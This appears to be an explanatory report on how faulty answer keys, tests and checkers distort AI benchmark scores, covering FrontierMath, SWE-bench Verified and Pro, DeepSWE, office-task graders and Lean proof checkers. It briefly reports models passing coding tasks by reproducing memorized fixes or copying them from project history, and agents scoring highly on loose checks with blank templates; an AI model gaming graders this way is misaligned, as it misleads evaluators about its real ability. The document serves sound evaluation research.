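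The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, on the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of Tier 4. If no system could have earned a point on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 would have been 62%. The actual maximum was probably higher, because a system can sometimes match the key despite flawed wording.

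The rise from 31% in January to 88% in June therefore reflects both better models and better problems, and separating the two effects would require grading the same models' submissions under both versions. Claude Fable 5's lead on Tier 4 could also have been quite different under the old version, because it amounts to about five of the 41 private problems, and Epoch AI had just corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems.

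### Why wrong keys cost the strongest systems most

A system can lose a point to a wrong key only on a question that it answers correctly, and stronger systems answer more questions correctly. Suppose a share *w* of the keys are wrong, a system truly answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, and its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key. If the wrong keys fall evenly over the questions, its expected score is

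*p*(1 − *w*),

and it loses *pw*. With 10% of the keys wrong, four systems would score as follows:

| Truly correct | Expected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 |
| 60% | 54% | 6 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 |
| 98% | 88.2% | 9.8 |

The systems' ranking stays the same, but the gaps between their scores shrink, and no system can score above 90%. Error rates can be distorted more than scores. The best system's apparent error rate rises from 2% to 11.8%, almost six times the true figure, while the weakest system's rises only from 80% to 82%. A benchmark can therefore seem to have plenty of room for improvement when most of the remaining failures are errors in the key.

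Errors in an answer key may well be more common on hard questions, where question writers make more mistakes and fewer people can catch them. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are hard and that the key is wrong on 10 of those 20. A system that answers everything correctly scores 90, and one that answers only the easy questions correctly scores 80. With a correct key they would score 100 and 80, so the errors cut the stronger system's lead from 20 points to 10.

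On multiple-choice tests, wrong answers sometimes match wrong keys. A system that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on average however many keys are wrong, but a perfect system loses a point for each wrong key. If a wrong key reflects a common misconception, a system that makes the same mistake gains a point and can overtake a better system. On FrontierMath, where lucky guesses are very unlikely, a match with a wrong key would suggest that the system had repeated the author's mistake or had seen the key.

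### Questions that every system fails

Good systems keep failing the same questions when the key is wrong, which helps reveal the errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice, which makes it possible to count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers fail. By the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

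Guo's formula for this effect is short. If *π* is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of images that every classifier fails, and *c* the share of mislabeled images that every classifier fails, then the share of wrong labels among the failed images is

*πc* / *f*.

Here *π* is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8%, and the result is 61%, so *c* must be about 21%. The same figures imply that the 66 classifiers all failed together on fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled images, so they were about twelve times as likely to all fail on a mislabeled image.

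Adding another classifier usually removes some correctly labeled images from the set that every classifier gets wrong, because even a hard image is easy for some model. It removes fewer mislabeled images, because a classifier is marked correct on those only if it makes the same mistake as the label. Each time the set shrank by half, the share of wrong labels in it grew by a factor of about 1.4. For 71% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognized, which is what a search for hard images is meant to find.

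Making a benchmark harder by keeping only what current models fail can raise its share of wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers. Scoring against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. The increase in wrong labels is not inevitable, however. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects after the models had failed them, and the error rate based on one annotator's labels was 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself.

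Benchmark builders can use the same pattern to find wrong keys with little effort. McGee and colleagues reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions were hard, relied on images, or were impossible to answer without an earlier question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of math problems, sent the questions that no model solved back to their authors for another review. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts examined the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and, as a control, 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. The control matters because reviewing only the questions that models got wrong would miss any wrong key that matches the models' answers.

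A reference answer flagged by a model still needs to be checked, because the flag may be wrong. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, a separate model flagged possible material problems in 443 of roughly 1,530 reference entries. Manual review confirmed defects in between half and three quarters of them, depending on the group. The model's first instructions had also been faulty, and correcting them removed hundreds of its more serious flags.

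### When rankings survive correction

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether correcting the answer key changes how models rank, using twelve models and 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. Their auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and a random 60 that all twelve answered correctly. The auditor saw the questions in mixed order, without knowing which group each came from or how any model had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the key. Whenever the auditor flagged a key, a second reviewer with instructions to defend the key examined the flag, which stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

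The auditor flagged 136 questions and 125 flags stood:

| Group | Questions | Flags upheld | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve correct | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row suggests that the auditor did not flag questions indiscriminately. It also flagged a much larger share of the questions that every model missed, as Guo's results would predict. But only 25 of the 125 flags were for a key that the audit judged wrong or outdated. The rest were for questions with more than one reasonable answer or a flawed statement. One question that every model missed asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is enough on its own to measure outcomes after a stroke. The key is "yes", but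 all twelve models answered "no". Both reviewers were AI systems, and models can share a mistake, so a clinician still needs to judge the flags.

Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved 0.31 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had tied at 86.83%. The percentages imply that Pro had matched the key on 28 of the flagged questions and Flash on 19.

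The ranking was stable partly because 65 of the removed questions could not have affected it. A question that every system fails lowers every score by one point and leaves the order unchanged. Only the other 60 could separate the models, and their effects were too small or too evenly spread to change the order outside the tie. However, the audit left out 1,076 questions on which the four leaders were either all right or all wrong and at least one other model differed from them. If the leaders were all wrong by the key on some of these, an error in the key could have favored a weaker model.

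Removing one question changes the difference between two systems by at most one point, so a lead of 13 questions survives the removal of any 12. Correcting the keyed answer to a question can change the difference by two points, if one system matched the old answer and the other matches the new one, so a lead is certain to survive only if it is more than twice the number of corrected answers. A smaller lead may also survive, depending on which system answered the faulty questions correctly.

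## Checking code by running tests

A correct program can be written in too many ways for an answer key to list, but a harness can run each submission and check what it does. The harness can accept any code that behaves correctly, as long as the tests check everything in the specification and nothing more. Tests from real software projects often miss some of the specified requirements and enforce others that the specification doesn't include.

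### From a patch to a verdict

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from the history of open-source projects. Someone reported a problem (an "issue"), and a developer answered with a pull request, a proposed change that contained the fix and some new tests. The benchmark's builders restore the project to its state before the fix and give an AI system the issue and the code, but not the tests. The system's submission is a patch, a set of edits to the project's files. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading, which comes down to four steps:

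1. The harness applies the patch to a copy of the project.
2. It runs the new tests, which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it.
3. It runs older tests that passed both before and after the fix, to see whether the patch broke anything else.
4. It accepts the patch only if every test in both groups passes.

One task from Django, a framework for building websites, was to stop a date field from crashing when a request contained a very large year. The new test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0" for such a date, but the issue does not mention this requirement. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a patch could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That patch would stop the crash, but the harness would reject it.

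Even a fair test gives a wrong verdict if the harness runs it badly or misreads the result. Language models sometimes reproduce a developer's fix exactly. These copies should pass, so any recorded failure is the harness's error. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) looked for such errors in an archive of repairs to Java programs. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had reproduced the fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's, a difference that could easily decide which model ranks higher.

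The code that reads test logs can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of patch-checking studies, reports that correcting this code changed 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, even though the tests stayed the same. It also describes an older setup for repairing PHP itself, in which the patched version of PHP helped to judge its own tests.

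### Why one developer's tests make a poor standard

Developers write tests for a pull request to check whether one particular change works. The tests can call a new function by name, because the developer has just written it, or check the exact wording of a message the team has agreed on. This causes no trouble in the original project, but a benchmark uses the same tests to judge patches from systems that never saw the developer's code or the team's discussion.

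In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reported issue was that the software ignored a setting called "copy". The test requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is going away) with specific wording that includes two version numbers. The developers settled on that wording while discussing the pull request. A system given only the issue might reasonably make the setting work, and it would fail the test.

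OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labeling each one, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

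The screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests enforced details of one implementation in 49 of these tasks and checked for functions that the task description did not request in 26. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

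A task from pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code, has an overly strict test. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram feature to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, so that a variable marked as text is shown that way. The developer's fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it. The harness rejects a patch that produces the right diagram but gives its helper a different name, because the import fails and none of the file's tests run.

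The overly broad test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The reported bug was that the function missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0 is a solution of *x*⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17) because 17² is a multiple of 17. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and one of its changes made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other issues.

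The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and a test that rejects correct work makes failure more likely, so faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented. If the engineers were right about all 82, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks have a material fault; the audit did not examine the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak, because a model passes those easily and the task then never enters the sample.

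Overly strict tests can also favor a system that has seen the answer over one that programs better but hasn't seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from a later Django release. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

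### How common overly strict tests are

Aggarwal and Hu estimated the rate of overly strict tasks across all 500. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the specification and the new tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overly strict only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known labels, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. The labeled tasks were clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

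The two models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the new tests. The loosened tests had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the developer's fix and a set of patches that had passed before. In the regrading, 61% of the failed patches passed.

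Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The difference between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tests is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were rejecting correct work, but it doesn't show that the whole 61% was correct. If it were, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, so the flagged tests lowered their scores by at most 12 percentage points.

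### Tests that accept wrong code

Other tests check too little. Another Django task involves changing how the software passes a database password to an outside program, which accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but the only password in the tests is "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 accepted patches that skip the conversion and fail if the password is a number. The seriousness of this fault is debatable, since the issue never mentions numeric passwords, but the original tests could not have revealed it.

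Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests on half of SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never reached. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject any that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the system dropped from first place to fifth.

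Some of those rejections may be wrong, because the model had the developer's fix in front of it when it wrote the tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 in which the new tests depended on behavior specific to the developer's patch. They revised or removed those tests, but any they missed would reject correct alternatives. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), found that 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong, but that rate covers only the 26 Verified tasks where it had already found weak tests.

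Correcting weak tests lowers scores on Verified and correcting strict ones raises them, with the largest changes in each direction being roughly similar in size. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a system's total score, but the effect varies by system because weak tests favor systems that do the minimum and strict tests penalize those that find unusual solutions.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

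SWE-Bench Pro has larger tasks than Verified, and its builders added lists of requirements to make the tests fairer. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports the results of OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, which the company had recommended in February.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents examined the project, ran tests and looked into common failures, after which a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task on their own before looking at the automated analysis, and they found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew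 its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests require details of one implementation | False rejection |
| Underspecified task | Tests require behavior that the task omits and a reader could not infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little of the request | False acceptance |
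| Misleading task | The description points toward behavior that the tests reject | False rejection |

The "underspecified" category is what OpenAI had earlier called overly wide tests, as in the SymPy example. The new name attributes the problem to the description instead of the tests, but both names refer to the same mismatch between the two.

People and agents differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low, because neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes the tests leaves no such record, so the filter could have missed some low-coverage tests.

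A smaller audit that did not start from failures supports this suspicion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and often found tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task required registration by invitation without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task had an incorrect test, which expected "false" as the result of checking whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The project's developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had already copied the old test.

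A system can still pass a broken task. If the engineers were right about the 249, only 482 sound tasks remain, and a system that solved all of those and no others would score 66%. The best system scored 80.3%, so it would have passed at least 105 broken tasks too. It may have guessed the hidden details, remembered them, benefited from weak tests or found the answer in the project's files. The tests can't show which, because they check only the final code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project's history.

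### DeepSWE and its makers' audit of a rival

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks that its staff wrote from scratch. Epoch AI describes the DeepSWE checkers as hand-written programs that test observable behavior instead of a specific implementation. To support DeepSWE, Datacurve also measured errors in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it hoped to displace.

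Datacurve's short account reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro, without denominators. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and asked a language model whether each patch solved the problem. This gave 8.5% false positives and 24% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

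VentureBeat also reports that about 32% of the verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong. That figure is consistent with the 8.5% and 24% only if both are shares of all attempts, in which case they add up to 32.5%. If instead 8.5% of incorrect patches passed and 24% of correct patches failed, the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%, and the 32% would come from mistakenly adding two rates with different denominators.

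Reading the published figures as false rejection and false acceptance rates can make the harness look much better than it was. For example, suppose that out of every 100 patches, it accepted 50, of which 8.5 were wrong, and rejected 50, of which 24 were right. Then 65.5 patches were right and 34.5 were wrong, so the false rejection rate was 24/65.5, or 37%, and the false acceptance rate was 8.5/34.5, or 25%.

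The sample was also modest. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, reports 789 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and 735 on DeepSWE. If those counts are right, the 0.3% for DeepSWE represents about two attempts.

A later study, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found far more wrong acceptances on DeepSWE. An AI agent examined each accepted submission, listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for any that the code seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task called for the behavior being tested.

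| Benchmark | Accepted submissions | Refuted | Share of accepted | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 15% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 20% |

If Datacurve's 0.3% is also a share of all attempts, the two estimates for DeepSWE differ by a factor of more than 60. Much of the gap probably comes from how hard each auditor looked. Datacurve's model judged whether a patch did what the task asked, while Yao and colleagues' agents ran code and searched for any input that would break it. One of their refuted programs was plainly wrong: it cut the end off a compressed file, leaving it unreadable, because the official test checked only that the file was shorter. Another had a real bug that many users would never encounter, failing only when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse order.

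The table shows that passing a purpose-written test suite is still weak evidence that a large program meets every requirement. It does not show that DeepSWE has the weakest tests of the three. DeepSWE's tasks are much larger, with reference solutions that average 668 added lines, so each submission can miss more requirements. Its submissions also came from many models, while one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced all those for Verified and Pro. The 7.6% for Verified is well below the 19.8% in *SWE-ABS*, perhaps because the submissions differed, and perhaps because Yao and colleagues required each new test to match a requirement in the task.

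### Checking files and applications

Agents that operate a computer may hand in a spreadsheet, a calendar entry or a slide deck. The harness starts the agent on a prepared machine. After the agent finishes, a checking program inspects the final state of the files or applications. It might look for a file with a certain name, compare totals or check the order of rows.

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, studied such checkers in September 2026. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two faults as in coding tests. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of work in desktop applications, the agent must schedule a meeting, and a small difference in formatting or timing earns zero, the same as doing nothing. Elsewhere, loose checks let an agent score over 80% by submitting a blank template or the unedited original file.

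The main experiment tested whether checkers detect an error that would ruin a document. Coding models had written 603 checkers for Scale's own office tasks, and every one gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because that number was one item among many in a weighted average.

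Passing the reference answer had shown only that the checkers would accept one correct submission, not that they would reject wrong ones. Shi and colleagues recommend making the key facts a strict condition, so that a document with the wrong headline figure fails however good the rest is. This makes any mistake in the condition much more serious. Another OSWorld task involves dozens of steps and ten files, but a single comparison with a reference file decides the whole score, and a leading model got 0 while two weaker ones got 1.

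### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest way to fix an overly strict test is to loosen it, which took a median of 11 changed lines in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment. But a test can be loosened so much that it accepts wrong answers. In a pylint task, the loosened test accepted any full file path that contained the tool's name, so the wrong path "/tmp/pylint" would have passed. Someone has to decide for each task which details the specification leaves open.

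Adding the missing details to the specification avoids that risk, but it changes what the benchmark measures. SWE-Bench Pro did this, and the LessWrong audit found that its lists of requirements often described parts of the original implementation that no test checked. A system that follows such a list has less chance to show that it can design a solution, and it does extra work for no credit.

Adding test inputs helps when the tests cover too little. For a fixed set of patches, though, more tests can only reduce the number accepted, so each addition risks rejecting a correct patch. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software, added test cases where wrong fixes had passed and removed conditions that enforced one method, such as a tight limit on how many steps a calculation may take. Making these changes requires reviewers who understand the science. New inputs also need expected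 results, unless the harness generates them only to find where two accepted programs disagree (covered in a later section).

Writing tasks from scratch lets the same people write the description and the tests together, and leaves no public fix for a model to memorize. It also takes expert time, which keeps the benchmarks small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so each is worth almost one percentage point. The results above also suggest that even careful authors leave many requirements untested.

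Auditing every accepted submission can find errors that tests written in advance miss. On DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, the audit by Yao and colleagues refuted 43% of the accepted submissions, while new tests from the *SWE-ABS* method rejected 8.5%. But the cost grows with the number of submissions. Based on their figures, the full audit cost about $9 per accepted submission, or roughly $26,000 across the three benchmarks. Auditing each submission separately also means that different submissions face different tests, which makes them harder to compare. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that audited a few submissions per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It cut the cost by 85% and caught 72% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted. But only about half of the cheaper version's refutations matched those of the full audit. The researchers believe this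 was mainly because vague task descriptions allowed more than one reading.

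## Checking formal proofs by computer

A formal proof, unlike a test suite, covers every case of a statement, and software can check each step. This removes most of the gaps described in the last section, but it makes the statement more important, because the software cannot check whether the statement says what people meant.

Mathematicians have long wanted software that can check proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After four years of review, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014. AI has since made such work much faster. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof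 of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

### How Lean checks a proof

The Fermat proof is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is a tool for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. His main reason for using it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

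Lean processes a proof in two stages. First, a large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI system wrote, including shortcuts and automated steps, into a minimal language that makes every step explicit. Then a small program called the kernel checks each step of the translation against Lean's logical rules. A fault in the elaborator's automation can make a correct proof fail, but it should not make an incorrect one pass, because the kernel still checks the result.

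Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean normally uses three:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Mathematicians can group objects and treat all the members of a group as one object, as a 12-hour clock does with 1:00 and 13:00.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that is not empty.

An author can declare extra axioms, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, also counts as an extra axiom. A harness therefore needs to check which axioms a proof uses as well as whether the kernel accepts it.

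### Comparator, step by step

*Comparator* is a Lean proof checker from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops the language. It uses two files. The organizer writes a trusted challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system submits an untrusted solution file, which repeats the statement and supplies a proof.

Suppose the challenge is to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Comparator then does the following:

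1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It builds and exports the solution file in the same way.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on. "Prime" must mean the same thing in both files.
4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects the solution if any is not on the organizer's list. This also excludes proofs that still contain `sorry`.
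5. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel, which checks every step.

If all of this succeeds, the solution proves the organizer's statement from the permitted axioms. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy challenge file, a working sandbox and a correct kernel. The organizer can reduce the reliance on a single kernel by turning on an optional second one, nanoda, which is written in a different programming language. Comparator then accepts a false proof only if both kernels are wrong about it.

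Some challenges also ask for a definition. For example, a challenge might leave a number blank and ask for a proof that it is greater than 37, and Comparator would accept 38. On harder questions, a definition can meet the formal requirements without giving the answer the organizer wanted, and Comparator cannot detect this. Its documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every solution that supplies a definition.

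A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. Comparator rejects both false arguments and sound arguments with one unfinished step, so a rejection only leaves the theorem unverified. Refuting the theorem would take a proof of its negation.

### SafeVerify and lean-eval

*SafeVerify* is another checker that compares a target file with a submission. It takes both files in compiled form, runs their contents through the kernel again, and checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement. Definitions must also match unless the target left them unfinished, and it allows only the three standard axioms.

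SafeVerify and Comparator differ mainly in how much they check. SafeVerify normally rechecks the submitted file but not the files it imports, and its documentation advises users to screen for some language features separately. Comparator builds both files itself, exports them and sends the whole solution to the kernel, so the organizer has to trust less. SafeVerify has versions for several older releases of Lean, so it is useful for checking proofs that AI developers published earlier. It has been used to check some submissions to the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

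*Lean Eval* uses Comparator to score many submissions to the same problems. The person who sets a problem writes the trusted statement once, and software uses it to generate a workspace that every solver can copy. Solvers write their proofs in separate files and may use anything in Mathlib. A problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission with both Lean's kernel and nanoda turned on. Two systems can therefore submit completely different proofs and have them checked in the same way, whereas the coding tests in the last section sometimes rejected a repair because it gave a function a different name.

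The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automated checks confirm that the problem statements compile under both, but not that they mean the same thing. If a definition changed between versions, two systems could prove slightly different theorems under the same problem name. The benchmark records the Lean version and the exact state of the problem set with each result, so readers can at least investigate such differences.

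The verdicts also leave out a lot about the systems. According to Lean's introduction to the leaderboard, the benchmark does not measure whether a proof is readable or reusable. The organizer usually dropped problems that Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics, could solve with a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. Entrants also submit finished proofs, which do not show how much computing or human help went into them. The leaderboard is therefore much better evidence that the theorems are proved than that one system is better than another.

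### A contest in which both answers need evidence

A system can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question in mathematics, so SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* requires evidence for either answer. Its problems concern magmas, which are sets with one operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. For each problem, the system is given two equations and must decide whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The problems come from the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started.

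In one example, a system must decide whether the equation *x* = *x* · *y*, true for all *x* and *y*, implies *x* = *x* · *x*. It does, because *y* can be any element, including *x*. A system that answers "true" must submit this argument as a Lean proof.

The reverse implication is false, and a system that answers "false" must submit a magma that is a counterexample. The set {0, 1} works if *x* · *y* always equals *y*. Then 0 · 0 = 0 and 1 · 1 = 1, so the first equation holds. But 0 · 1 = 1, so *x* = *x* · *y* fails when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Lean can confirm this by checking every combination of values.

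The first stage of the contest required only a yes or no answer. A system that guessed would score 50% on average on the main practice set, which has 500 true and 500 false implications, but it would score nothing in the second stage. The judge generates the formal goal from the two equations and the system's own answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. Errors in a key, which lowered strong systems' scores on the benchmarks described earlier, therefore cannot affect its verdicts.

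The judge returns one of five statuses. "Accepted" means that the result is verified, while "unparsed" and "malformed" mean that the judge could not read the answer properly. "Incomplete proof" covers placeholders and banned axioms. "Incorrect" means that Lean rejected the proof, so a right answer with a faulty proof can receive this label. The judge stops after 300 seconds, so it can fail a valid proof that takes too long to check.

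Systems may try again after a rejection, with a limit of one hour per problem in the contest's solo track. An attempt passes only if Lean can check the proof, so the extra attempts mostly let a system repair its proof.

A simple program that searches for small counterexamples, without any AI model, solves roughly 40% to 50% of the main practice set, so even a high score should be compared with this baseline. A system that solves half of the problems has shown little beyond what the search can do.

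### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The organizers of that contest can generate every formal statement automatically because the equations are simple. For most theorems, a person has to translate the statement into Lean, and a small mistake can change its meaning.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the formal version reads as follows:

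For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

This statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The translation has dropped the hypothesis that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. Any system could disprove this version in a line or two. In a contest that accepted disproofs, the checker would rightly accept that submission, and a careless writer would report that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

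An omitted condition can also make a statement too easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose an organizer writes it as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* greater than *N* whose difference is at most 2," but forgets to require that *p* and *q* be different. A solver can then use the same prime for both, and the proof needs only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Comparator would accept this proof, and every step would be valid, but it would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

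In a comparison of AI systems, a formal statement that is too easy is more dangerous than one that is false. Repeated failures to prove a false statement may lead someone to look at it again, but when the systems succeed on one that is too easy, the organizer has less reason to suspect a mistake.

### Why people still have to read the statement

Someone who knows Lean can easily read a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other statements are much longer because Mathlib does not yet contain the definitions they need. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines in addition to Mathlib.

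The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, presents a similar problem. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of it in October 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

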